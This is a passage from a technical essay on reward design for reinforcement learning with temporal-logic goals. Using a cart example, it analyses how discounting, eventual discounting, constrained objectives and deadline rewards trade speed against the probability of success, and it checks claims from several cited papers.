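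0.99⁻¹ + 0.99⁻² + … + 0.99⁻²⁹ ≈ 33.8

times the score range instead of 30 times, which makes it about 271. The correction grows quickly with heavier discounting. At 0.95 the factor is 68.5, and at 0.9 it is about 202, for a bonus of more than 1,600.

With the right factor and no randomness, a simpler argument replaces the swap. Each policy produces a single trace, so we only need to compare the traces' totals. If the cart can stay in the safe set once it arrives, a trace that arrives later loses at least one bonus, which outweighs anything it can gain in scores. The best policy is therefore the one with the shortest trace. The same group adopted this definition of fastest for deterministic systems in 2024.

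Chance makes the threshold unreliable again. Suppose one action brings the cart home at step 5 with probability 0.51 and otherwise at step 6, and another does so with probability 0.50. The first is faster by any reasonable definition. If its score is −8 outside the safe set and the other's is −1, the bonus must exceed 3,842 for the first to have the higher expected total, even without discounting. An advantage of one percentage point adds only a hundredth of the bonus on average, while the bad scores count on every run. A smaller advantage would require a larger bonus, so no threshold that uses only the scores and the length of the episode can cover every stochastic system.

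Leaving out the score avoids this. If the reward is b at each step inside and 0 outside, and the cart stays once it is home, the expected total without discounting is

b × [P(T ≤ 0) + P(T ≤ 1) + … + P(T ≤ 30)].

If some policy has the best chance of being home by every deadline, it makes every term in the sum as large as possible and so collects the most reward. Any other policy that collects as much has the same chance of meeting each deadline up to step 30. This holds for any positive bonus, and also with discounting, which gives later deadlines less weight. When no such policy exists, as with a short route that can fail, the policy with the largest sum is a trade-off between the chance of success and speed.

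The drawback is that the learner gets no guidance until it first reaches the safe set by luck. One way to keep the guidance is to reward changes in the score rather than the score itself. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, note that such rewards, known as potential-based shaping, are guaranteed not to alter the original task. For the cart, the score inside the safe set counts as 0, and the reward added at each step is γ times the new score, minus the old score. Over a whole trip home, these added rewards sum to minus the starting score, whichever path the cart takes. On its wide swing around the shelf, the cart loses reward on the way out and regains it on the way in, so the bonus no longer has to outweigh that loss.

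### Holding now, or having held once

So far, the bonus has depended on whether the cart is in its safe set at the current step. If φ is instead "eventually safe" and the method scores the trace from its beginning, φ holds from the first arrival onward, so the bonus continues even if the cart leaves again. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors work this way, because their value for "eventually" can never fall.

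A bonus for having been inside the safe set once and a bonus for being inside it now create the same pressure to arrive early, but only the second rewards staying. Suppose the cart enters the set at step 5, leaves at step 6 and has a score of −1 for the rest of the episode. With a bonus of 10 at each step for having been inside once, it collects 260 from step 5 on, as much as a cart that stays. With a bonus of 10 at each step it is inside, it collects 10 − 25 = −15.

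ASAP-Phi's definitions describe the second kind, since they write the recovery target as a condition on the current state. But the appendix reports that the reaching tasks used "eventually", with an interval of 0 to 10 steps. The behavior this rewards depends on how much of the trace the method scores. Liu and colleagues propose scoring only the most recent d steps. If the formula covers that whole window, the cart keeps its bonus for d − 1 steps after leaving the safe set. With d = 10, it could be in the safe set only at every tenth step and still lose none of its bonus. Liu and colleagues mention that training with "always" instead gave similar results, but their success rate counts any trace that reaches the target in time, so it wouldn't show whether the cart stayed there.

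Balakrishnan and Deshmukh reward present behavior by removing the formula's outer operator. For both "eventually φ" and "always φ", the reward at each step is the score of φ from that step, computed over a short window. The cart is therefore rewarded for being safe now. The drawback is that "eventually safe" and "always safe" produce the same reward, so the outer operator doesn't affect what the controller learns.

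A bonus for having been inside the goal region once depends on history, so it breaks the Markov property. ASAP-Phi stores the trace to compute the reward but gives the policy only the current state. The critic therefore has to assign the same value to two carts at the same position, even if only one has already been in the region, and the policy can't act differently depending on whether the cart still needs to get there quickly.

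Adalat and Belardinelli add the monitor's memory to the state, much as one does when taking the product with an automaton, and prove that the policy then needs no further history. Their definition of the combined state includes only the monitor's discrete state, but the reward also depends on the monitor's stored values, so in practice the policy needs those as input too. For the cart, one extra bit that records whether it has been home yet is enough.

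## Speed against the probability of succeeding at all

The short route saves the cart ten steps, but with probability 1 − p the cart never gets home. Any reward that favours early arrival determines how much extra risk of never arriving is acceptable to save those ten steps, even if the designer never chose that amount.

### Break-even points for the two routes

Suppose the cart receives a bonus b at every step inside its safe set and nothing outside, from step 0 to step 30. Without discounting, the short route earns 26b when it works and nothing when it fails, while the long route always earns 16b. The short route has the higher expected return when

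p > 16/26 ≈ 0.615,

the same threshold as for a deadline that is equally likely to fall on any step from 1 to 30.

At p = 0.65, the best policy under this reward strands the cart in 35% of runs, although the long route would never strand it.

The bonus cancels out, so increasing it doesn't make the learner more careful. (ASAP-Phi needs a large bonus only to outweigh the scores outside the safe set, which are zero here.) A constant penalty c for each step outside doesn't move the threshold either, because every run's total reward is −31c plus (b + c) for each step inside. This holds only if a stuck cart keeps receiving the penalty. If the reward is only a step penalty and getting stuck ends the episode, failing incurs a smaller total penalty than taking the long route, so the learner prefers the short route at every p, including zero.

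The threshold depends on the length of the episode. If the last step is H instead of 30, the short route is preferred when p > (H − 14)/(H − 4). The threshold is 0.896 for H = 100 and 0.990 for H = 1,000, so shorter training episodes produce a policy that takes more risks.

With a discount factor γ and no cut-off, a cart that arrives at step T earns bγᵀ/(1 − γ) in total. The short route wins when pγ⁵ > γ¹⁵, so

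p > γ¹⁰.

The threshold γ¹⁰ is 0.904 for γ = 0.99 and 0.349 for γ = 0.9. A single bonus b on arrival at step T gives the same thresholds, because its discounted value is bγᵀ. If we again read the discount as a random deadline, γ¹⁰ is the probability that the deadline doesn't fall within the ten extra steps.

The table shows how large p must be for the short route to win.

| Discount factor | No time limit | Episode ends at step 30 |
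| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.304 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.584 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.612 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 1 | approaching 0.615 |

When episodes are cut off at step 30, increasing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 barely raises the threshold, and no discount factor below 1 brings it above 0.615. A designer who wants a more careful cart has to lengthen the episodes or have the critic add an estimate of the reward that would have followed step 30.

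### As the discount factor approaches 1

For a goal that the cart has to reach only once, there is a general rule. Let the reward be 1 on arrival, so that a run is worth γᵀ, or 0 if it never arrives. When (1 − γ)T is small, γᵀ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)T. Averaging over all runs gives

value ≈ P(T < ∞) − (1 − γ) × P(T < ∞) × E[T | T < ∞].

The value is the satisfaction probability minus a small time penalty that applies only to successful runs. As γ approaches 1, the penalty shrinks to zero, while differences in satisfaction probability stay the same. A system with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their satisfaction probabilities. Once the time penalty is below that difference, the learner maximizes satisfaction probability first and uses time only to break ties,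 which is the safest-first rule.

For p = 0.95, the switch from the short route to the long one comes at γ = 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.9949, while the approximation gives 0.9951. The switch comes at 0.9990 for p = 0.99 and at 0.9999 for p = 0.999. In general, if the safer policy's probability of success is higher by Δ and it takes D more steps, 1 − γ has to be below roughly Δ/D for the safer policy to be preferred.

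The designer usually doesn't know Δ before training. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of two practical obstacles to using a discount factor close to 1, since how close it must be depends on the environment's unknown dynamics. The other is that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

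A discount factor γ closer to 1 also weakens the preference for speed. If both routes are certain to work, arriving at step 5 rather than step 15 raises the return by about 10% at γ = 0.99, but by only 0.1% at γ = 0.9999. A learner with noisy estimates could easily miss a difference that small, so a γ chosen to protect the satisfaction probability may leave the cart on the slower route.

The rule also needs the expected time to be finite. The cart with the faulty motor on the endless track is certain to get home, but its expected travel time is infinite. Its discounted value is (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ, or 0.868 at γ = 0.99. A one-step shortcut that strands it 12% of the time has a value of 0.871, so the learner would take the shortcut. At γ = 0.9999 the slow journey has a value of 0.986, well above the shortcut's, but the gap between that value and 1 has shrunk only about tenfold while 1 − γ has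 shrunk a hundredfold.

### When the cart has to keep coming back

For goals such as G F safe, which the cart meets by returning to its safe set again and again, more patience can make the learner take more risks. Voloshin and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions, which we adapt here to the cart. The sure action puts the cart on a loop that passes through the safe set every second step, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. The risky action satisfies the formula only with probability α, because it keeps the cart in the safe set forever with that probability and otherwise leaves it stuck outside forever.

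With a reward of 1 for each step inside the safe set, and counting from the first arrival, the two actions are worth

sure: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²),

risky: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the risky action wins when

α > 1/(1 + γ).

Voloshin and colleagues state that the risky action wins for any α between ½ and 1, whatever the discount factor γ, but their own formula contradicts this. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the sure action is worth 1.33 and the risky one 1.2. The risky action wins only if α exceeds a threshold, which is 0.667 for γ = 0.5, 0.526 for γ = 0.9 and 0.503 for γ = 0.99, and approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. Jackermeier and Abate use the same example with α = 0.99 and state that the risky action wins for discount factors between 0.01 and 1, which is correct to two decimal places.

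Despite the mistake, ordinary discounting is still unsuitable. For it to favor the sure action at α = 0.95, the discount factor would have to be below 0.053. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 0.3% of its full value, which is too little to train a useful controller.

Setting γ close to 1 fails here because, as γ approaches 1, the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the long-run share of steps on which the cart collects the reward. That share is ½ for the sure action and averages α for the risky one. If the cart only has to reach the goal once, the automaton stays in its accepting state after arrival, so every successful run has a share of 1 and the average share equals the satisfaction probability. When successful runs can have different shares, a policy can make up for failed runs by collecting the reward more often in successful ones.

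### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues remove this advantage by discounting only at visits to accepting states. The first visit is worth 1, the next γ, the one after that γ², and the steps in between add no discount. Every run that visits accepting states infinitely often then earns 1/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. In the example, the sure action earns 1/(1 − γ) and the risky one α/(1 − γ), so the sure action has the higher value for every α below 1.

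The method can still overrate runs that visit several times before they fail. A failed run with K visits earns (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). Let V be the expected total, P the satisfaction probability and O the average number of visits in failed runs. Since 1 − γᴷ is at most K log(1/γ),

P ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ P + log(1/γ) × O.

From this, Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest V falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

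2 log(1/γ) × (the largest O of any policy).

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Because (1 − γ)V is never below P, the best satisfaction probability is at most the chosen policy's (1 − γ)V. That value exceeds the chosen policy's P by at most log(1/γ) × O.

Suppose the cart patrols in laps, and on each lap it has a 1% chance of getting stuck before it reaches the safe set. It is certain to fail eventually, but it makes 99 visits on average before it does. At γ = 0.99, this policy's (1 − γ)V is about 0.50, so it scores higher than a policy that patrols forever in 45% of runs and fails immediately in the rest. The bound does not rule this out, because it is 1.99 here and two probabilities can differ by at most 1. At γ = 0.9999, the policy that always fails eventually scores only 0.01. Eventual discounting therefore still needs a discount factor near 1, but how near depends on the number of visits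 before failure rather than the time they take.

If some policies make arbitrarily many visits before failing, the largest O is infinite and the bound is uninformative. This can happen even in a tiny system if policies can act randomly. A cart that swerves into a ditch with probability ε on each lap makes about 1/ε visits first, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Voloshin and colleagues answer that finite systems need only deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many, and that computers have finite precision anyway. The largest O is then finite, but it may be very large. With a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per lap, 1 − γ would have to be well below one in a billion for the bound to be informative. Voloshin and colleagues also acknowledge that the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues still applies to their method.

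Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, also bound the difference between a discounted return and the satisfaction probability. Their bound depends on the number of accepting visits before a run is certain to fail, as above, and on the number of non-accepting states a successful run passes through before its success is certain. The second number grows with delay, so delay still affects how closely their return matches the satisfaction probability.

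For the two-route cart, the value under eventual discounting is exactly the satisfaction probability, because a failed run never visits the safe set. The long route therefore has the higher value for every p below 1 and any discount factor between 0 and 1. If both routes are certain to work, they have the same value, even if the cart waits a million steps before setting off.

Short training runs make speed matter again. In the policy-gradient version of the method, which adjusts the policy directly from the totals of sampled runs, Voloshin and colleagues add up rewards only to the last step of the run. Over a run that ends at step 30, the short route makes 26 visits and the long one 16. At γ = 0.99, those visits give (1 − γ)V of 0.230 and 0.149, so the short route scores higher once p exceeds 0.65. Delay leaves the score nearly unchanged only if runs are long enough for the later visits to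 be worth almost nothing.

Because reward is scarce, they add a technique called counterfactual experience replay. The program has the full automaton, so after each real move it computes how the automaton would have responded from each of its states and stores all the results as experience. In a task that alternates between a yellow and a red zone, an agent that reaches red by chance can learn from it even if it hasn't yet been to yellow. Replay clearly sped up learning on four of five tasks, all except a driving simulator. They judged the final policies by looking at trajectories, because measuring satisfaction probability in continuous systems is still an open problem. The tests compared the same method with and without replay, so they support the replay technique but don't compare eventual discounting with ordinary discounting.

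### Discounting every step on purpose

Jackermeier and Abate start from the same theorem but prefer efficient policies "even if their overall satisfaction probability might be slightly reduced". They object that eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that meets the goal, however long it takes. Their objective gives a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting state and applies the discount at every step.

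DeepLTL learns one policy for many formulas. Each training episode draws a random list of subgoals, each with conditions to avoid on the way. The policy gets a reward of 1 for completing the list and −1 for meeting a forbidden condition, either of which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Given a new formula, the program builds its automaton, searches it for all the ways to reach an accepting cycle, and turns each into such a list. It then follows the list with the highest learned value. Because that value reflects both risk and delay, the discount factor also affects which way of satisfying the formula the program picks.

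The discount factor determines how slight the reduction is. They set it separately for their three test environments: a 7 × 7 grid of letters (LetterWorld), a flat plane with overlapping coloured regions (FlatWorld) and a simulated robot among coloured zones (ZoneEnv). The table applies their discount factors to the two-route cart. It gives the p above which the short route wins when failure means getting stuck (reward 0) and when it means hitting an obstacle at step 5 (reward −1).

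| Environment | Discount factor | Failure by getting stuck | Failure by hitting an obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LetterWorld | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| FlatWorld | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The penalty for a forbidden condition makes the policy considerably more careful than the stated objective would, but only about failures that trigger the penalty. Ten steps is about the length of a whole LetterWorld task, which takes DeepLTL about 7 to 12 steps, but a small part of most ZoneEnv tasks, which take it 200 to 300. Under the stated objective, saving 100 steps in ZoneEnv would justify a substantial risk of getting stuck, about 18%.

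Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier systems on 16 formulas that none of them had seen in training. LTL2Action feeds the formula's structure to a neural network, while GCRL-LTL learns to reach individual subgoals and plans a sequence of them on the automaton. DeepLTL had the highest success rate on all 16, counting three ties, and took the fewest steps on 13. Four of the results, with success rate and average number of steps:

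| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LetterWorld: reach three letters in order, each time avoiding another | 72%, 28.8 | 82%, 14.6 | 97%, 12.1 |
| ZoneEnv: reach blue before magenta or yellow, then green | 69%, 332 | 87%, 303 | 90%, 203 |
| FlatWorld: reach magenta before green, and a green-blue overlap before yellow or orange | 7%, 32.4 | 73%, 41.3 | 86%, 43.9 |
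| FlatWorld: finish at yellow, or at a green-blue overlap followed by orange | 56%, 48.9 | 64%, 17.8 | 100%, 37.0 |

On the three formulas where another system took fewer steps, that system succeeded less often. Its average step count may be lower partly because it completes the task only from the easier starting positions.

In another test, similar to the two routes, the robot could go to a green or a yellow zone, but a forbidden blue zone made green the more dangerous choice. GCRL-LTL planned for green without accounting for this danger and succeeded in 9.2% of runs, compared with 50.2% for LTL2Action and 79.6% for DeepLTL.

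These results show that a policy trained with ordinary discounting can be both faster and more reliable than its competitors. But the competitors differ from DeepLTL in how they represent the task and how they plan, so the results don't isolate how much the discounting lowers the probability of success. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of DeepLTL, one with ordinary discounting and one with eventual discounting. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to build the eventual-discounting version but leave testing it to future work.

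For goals that the agent must meet repeatedly, the DeepLTL paper reports the average number of completed cycles per episode. DeepLTL averaged 17.8 cycles against 6.7 for GCRL-LTL on one LetterWorld task, and 4.2 against 3.1 on one ZoneEnv task. This measure has the same weakness as the reward, because a policy that cycles quickly but sometimes fails permanently can have a higher average than one that cycles slowly forever.

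### Ranking the two aims instead of adding them

Another approach is to maximise speed subject to satisfying the formula. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, require the policy to satisfy the formula with probability 1 and then maximise an ordinary discounted reward. They use a standard solver to find the policy, writing both requirements as linear constraints on how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with yes-or-no variables that tie the two sets of visit counts to a single policy.

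The constraint rules out the cart's short route whenever p is below 1. The designer can then penalise each step outside the safe set and use any discount factor, even 0.9, without putting the cart at risk. However, the solver needs the transition probabilities, and no policy meets the constraint if every route might fail.

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, drop both requirements. They look for the highest reward among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, whatever that is, and they learn from samples. Since a learner can't observe the satisfaction probability, they replace it with the eventually discounted value V and maximise

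R + λV,

where R is the discounted total of the other reward and λ is a weight. Suppose V is lower by more than ε for every policy that isn't the best at satisfying the formula. Such a policy loses more than λε, and the most it can gain from the other reward is (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. Any λ above

(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

therefore puts the formula first.

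For the cart, let R be a penalty of 1 per step outside the safe set, with both discount factors at 0.99. At p = 0.95, the theorem asks for a λ of about 20, although comparing the two routes directly shows that 0.9 is enough. At p = 0.999, the figures are about 1,000 and 91. No λ works for every p, so the designer again needs to know how much safer the long route is. (Strictly, the assumption fails for the cart, because a policy that takes the short route one time in a million has almost the same V as one that never does. The conclusion survives because R and V both change in proportion to how often the cart takes the short route, so one of the two pure choices is always best.)

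Shah and colleagues tune λ, the weight on the task, by trial and error. In one environment, an agent had to cycle between three coloured regions while avoiding a fourth, and could collect small bonuses elsewhere. With λ = 100 it never completed a cycle and collected 62.7 in bonuses. With λ = 300 it completed 2.0 cycles on average and collected 37.2, and with λ = 400 it completed 2.1 and collected 34.3.

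A high weight also does nothing until the agent has found the reward for the task. When Shah and colleagues combined the bonuses with the unshaped reward of Voloshin and colleagues, the learned policies completed no cycles in any of three environments. They therefore rewarded progress through the automaton. After each run, the program finds the path to an accepting state along which the agent got furthest, and rewards each step along it. The agent that completed 2.0 cycles at λ = 300 learned from this reward. The cart's automaton has only one step, from "not back yet" to "has been back", so this reward would add nothing before arrival. Rewarding improvements in the robustness score instead would help. Shah and colleagues used that variant in the other two environments, where agents completed 1.8 and 2.6 cycles on average. None of the three environments used speed as the other reward, so the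 method is still untested for training fast policies.

Kazemi and colleagues also put satisfying the formula first, but replace discounting with the average reward per step over an endless run. They assume that the system can get from any state to any other under some policy, which rules out getting permanently stuck. They also consider only formulas that stay true however many steps are added at the start, such as F safe and G F safe. The highest achievable probability of satisfying such a formula is then always 0 or 1, so there is never a choice between a fast, risky route and a slow, sure one. The average over an endless run also ignores any finite delay at the start, so arriving at step 5 is no better than arriving at step 15.

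One method for combining a formula with another reward has the agent collect the other reward most of the time. At each step, with a small probability, the agent switches into a mode where it receives a penalty at every step until it makes progress on the formula by taking an accepting transition. It then goes back to collecting the other reward.

Putting satisfaction ahead of reward doesn't keep the waits short. In a two-state example from Kazemi and colleagues, the agent earns 1 per step in one state and must visit the other infinitely often. The best policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns an average of 1, but the time between its visits grows without limit. A policy with finite memory can come within 1% of that average by visiting about once every 200 steps. If the cart earned its reward by carrying parts around the factory, the same ranking would send it back to its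 safe set less and less often, unless the designer also limited or penalized the wait.

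## Why meeting a deadline differs from being fastest

The most direct way to limit a wait is to set a deadline. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues call a policy deadline-safe if it takes the system from every allowed starting state to the target within T steps and keeps it out of the unsafe set for all T steps. They call a policy ASAP if no other policy reaches the target sooner from any starting state. They argue that researchers often reward speed when the task only requires meeting a deadline, and that this can produce fast controllers that miss the deadline.

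### The two propositions

The paper's example has two states, A and B. The system starts in A, must be in B within 2 steps, and can either stay or move at each step. A policy that moves at once arrives at step 1, and a policy that stays for one step and then moves arrives at step 2. Both are deadline-safe, but only the first is ASAP. This proves the paper's first proposition, that the set of deadline-safe policies can differ from the set of ASAP policies.

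The example doesn't quite fit the paper's own definition, in which a policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Such a policy can't stay in A once and then leave, because it is in the same state both times. The example of the cart with two routes avoids this problem. If the short route always works and the deadline is 20 steps, both routes are deadline-safe, but only the short one is ASAP.

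The second proposition is that if any policy is deadline-safe, every ASAP policy is too. If a supposedly ASAP policy arrived after the deadline from some starting state, the deadline-safe policy would arrive earlier from that state, so the first policy wouldn't be ASAP. Likewise, *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) notes that when all travel times in a network are fixed, finding the route most likely to arrive on time is the ordinary shortest-path problem.

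This undercuts the worry about fast controllers that arrive late. In a deterministic system, the fastest policy is late only if every policy is.

### What chance changes

The proof relies on each policy having a single arrival time from each starting state. Suppose the cart can choose between a route that always takes 10 steps and one that takes 4 steps with probability 0.8 and 24 steps with probability 0.2. The average on the uncertain route is

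0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 8 steps,

so it has the least expected time. With a deadline of 12, however, it is late in a fifth of runs, while the 10-step route is never late. The safest-first rule also picks the wrong route here, because both routes are certain to arrive eventually.

The proposition is true if "fastest" means having the best chance of arriving on time whatever the deadline, since that includes the deadline in question. But neither route is fastest in this sense. With a deadline of 6, the uncertain route arrives on time in 80% of runs and the other never does.

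A designer can also look for the policy with the lowest expected time among those certain to meet a deadline. Randour and colleagues do this for their employee, who must now always get to work within 60 minutes. Driving could take longer than that in heavy traffic, and so could relying on the train alone, because it can be delayed any number of times. The best plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37, compared with 45 for cycling all the way.

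Deadlines also make the calculation harder. For a known system, an algorithm can find the policy with the least expected time in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy meets a deadline with a given probability is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The running time of the method that Randour and colleagues describe grows with the deadline, and doubling the number of steps allowed roughly doubles the size of the problem.

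### Why the controller needs a clock

Let W(s, n) be the highest probability of reaching the safe set from state s with n steps left. It is 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside it when n = 0. Otherwise

W(s, n) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, n − 1).

Because n appears in the equation, the best action can depend on the time left as well as the state.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a car stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the car is one slot from the exit and has one step left, it should overtake, since 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first:

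- wait, then overtake if necessary: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- overtake, then overtake again if necessary: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

A policy whose only input is the car's position must treat the two situations alike, and can achieve at most 0.88 over two steps. When Pardo and colleagues trained such a policy on the full problem with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, it learned different poor strategies depending on the random seed. With the remaining time as an extra input, the same algorithm learned to adapt its risk-taking optimally.

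A missing clock also disrupts training. A cart 5 steps from home will probably get there in time with 20 steps left and can't with 3, but a critic without a clock must give both situations the same value. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time on 19 simulated control tasks. The clock improved performance and stability on several of them, especially when rewards weren't discounted, a setting in which training without a clock often diverged.

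Adding a clock greatly increases the number of values to store for a method that keeps a separate value for every state. In one test in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021), the system had 154 combinations of position and task progress, and adding a clock for 62-step episodes raised that to 9,548. A neural network needs only one more input for the clock, as in the tube method of Jagabathula and colleagues.

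A policy with a clock may also sacrifice what happens after the deadline. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, only the distance covered before time ran out counted, so a hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend a clock only when the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only to restart training from varied positions, the critic should add the estimated value of the last state, as though the run had continued. For the cart, a clock is appropriate if somebody needs it home by step 30.

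### Rewarding all on-time arrivals equally

The simplest reward for a deadline is 10 at step T if the cart is home and 0 otherwise. It gives all on-time policies the same total, but it gives a learner no guidance until the cart gets home by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore consider adding a reward for progress at each step, d(previous state) − d(new state), where d is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target. They reject this, saying it favours ASAP policies.

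That objection is mostly wrong when there is no discounting, which is the setting they later use. In their example, the target is three moves away and the deadline is 5. The progress rewards add up to the total distance covered, so arriving at step 3 or step 4 earns 3 + 10 = 13. Arriving at step 5 earns 12, but only because their formula gives the 10 instead of the last progress reward. Giving both would remove the difference. With a discount factor below 1, early progress is worth more, so the reward favours speed.

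The paper's own solution gives the cart progress rewards until it arrives, and 10 on its first arrival. The method then subtracts the progress rewards in parts over the remaining steps, or all at once if the cart arrives at step T, so each on-time run should total 10.

As written, the formula doesn't achieve this. At each step t after arrival, it subtracts the full sum of the cart's progress rewards divided by T − t + 1, the number of steps left including the current one. The divisor shrinks at every step while the sum stays the same, so the formula subtracts too much in total.

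| Reward at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrives at step 3, formula as written | 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 | −2 | 9 |
| Arrives at step 3, divisor fixed at 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| Arrives at step 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −2 | 10 |
| Arrives at step 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

If m steps remain after arrival, the cart gives back 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m times what it received. A cart that gets home at step 5 of 30 gives back 3.8 times as much. Either fixing the divisor on arrival or subtracting the amounts already given back from the total being divided solves the problem.

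Giving all on-time runs the same total does not ensure that meeting the deadline earns more than missing it, either. Liu and colleagues define a reward as "encouraging deadline-safe" if every deadline-safe policy earns the same total. A reward of zero at every step would meet that definition. Under the repayment reward, a cart that starts 15 steps from home and stops for good one step short keeps the reward for its progress and earns 14, while getting home would earn only 10.

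The version they use for their guarantee corrects this. The guidance is now −d at each step before arrival, plus a constant for the size of the target. A cart that hasn't arrived by step T has its guidance cancelled and receives −10. A collision brings the same penalty, though the episode then has to end, or the cart could still earn the 10 afterwards. If the repayments are also corrected, every on-time run totals 10 and every other run totals −10. For a policy that is on time with probability P, the expected total is

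10P − 10(1 − P) = 20P − 10.

The policy with the highest average reward is therefore the one most likely to meet the deadline, even in a stochastic system. If the cart's short route works 90% of the time, its average reward is 8. The long route's reward is −10 with a deadline of 12 and 10 with a deadline of 20.

Without the correction, this version can reward arriving later. If the guidance is −1 at every step outside and the deadline is 30, a cart that gets home at step 5 earns 21.3, while one that gets home at step 20 earns 46.7.

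### Keeping the reward history out of the state

Repayment breaks the Markov property, because two carts at the same place with the same time left may owe different amounts and so have different future rewards. Liu and colleagues restore the property by adding to the state the number of steps left, a flag for whether the cart has arrived, and a list of all past rewards, with one entry for each step up to the deadline. They call the result an R-MDP and point out that a list of rewards is smaller than a list of complete past states.

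A single number can replace the whole list, because the next instalment is the outstanding balance divided by the number of steps left.

Potential-based shaping removes the need for even that number. It rewards the cart for progress at every step, whether or not the cart has arrived, and treats the new distance at the last step as 0 wherever the cart is. These rewards add up to the starting distance in every run. An on-time run gets a further 10 for having arrived, so it earns exactly 10 more than a late run from the same start. The state needs only the clock and the flag.

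Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, use an even simpler reward. They add the remaining time to the state, treat the target and the unsafe set as places the system can't leave, and give a reward of 1 if the system is in the target when time runs out. They prove that the expected undiscounted total reward is exactly the probability of reaching the target in time without touching the unsafe set first. Because the remaining time is an input, one learned function covers many deadlines. For the two-route cart at its starting point, the function should give p with 12 steps left and 1 with 20.

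This reward provides no guidance along the way, so Hoshino and Nakahira also train the critic to satisfy the differential equation that the true probability obeys. They begin with ordinary actor-critic training, then gradually add a penalty for violating the equation. In their tests, training on the equation alone could settle on a nearly trivial solution, and the initial phase prevented this. They applied the method to a one-dimensional problem with a known answer and to a drifting car with eight state variables, including time. The penalty requires the system's equations of motion, so the method isn't suitable for a black-box system.

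### The probability guarantee

Since the expected total is 20P − 10, a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best possible has a chance of meeting the deadline that is within ε/20 of the best. Liu and colleagues combine this with an existing algorithm, delayed Gaussian process Q-learning (DGPQ), which has a PAC guarantee. With ε = 1 and a failure rate of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the learned policy's chance of meeting the deadline is within 5 percentage points of the optimum.

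This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues, because a goal with a deadline is always decided within a fixed number of steps. The required number of samples is polynomial in ε⁻¹, the inverse of the failure rate, the range of possible totals, and the covering number of the state space, which is roughly the number of small regions needed to cover that space. The covering number can be enormous if the state includes a list of past rewards. With a deadline of 30 and two distinguishable values per entry, there are about a billion possible lists. The original guarantee for DGPQ is for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Liu and colleagues replace its range of values with their own but don't prove that the guarantee carries over to undiscounted episodes.

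They tested the guarantee on a simulated motor with six possible actions and a deadline of 100 steps. After seven training episodes, the controller met the deadline from 98% of 50 random starting points. They conclude that this validates the guarantee, since no policy can exceed 100%, but the evidence is weaker than that. With 49 successes in 50 starts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to nearly 100%, so the controller could be more than 5 percentage points below the optimum. The 98% was also the highest rate reached, and the rate fluctuated afterwards. Finally, the guarantee is meant to hold in 95% of training runs, so checking it requires many runs.

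### What the comparison with other rewards shows

Liu and colleagues compared their deadline reward with a robustness score given as a reward at every step and with a reward based on distance to the target and the obstacle. They used soft actor-critic to train controllers with each reward. The tasks were to turn a motor to a target angle and to bring a rotating rigid body, such as a satellite, to a target orientation. The table gives the percentage of test starts from which the controller reached the target in time without a collision.

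| Task | Deadline (steps) | Deadline reward | Robustness reward | Distance reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor, reach-avoid | 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
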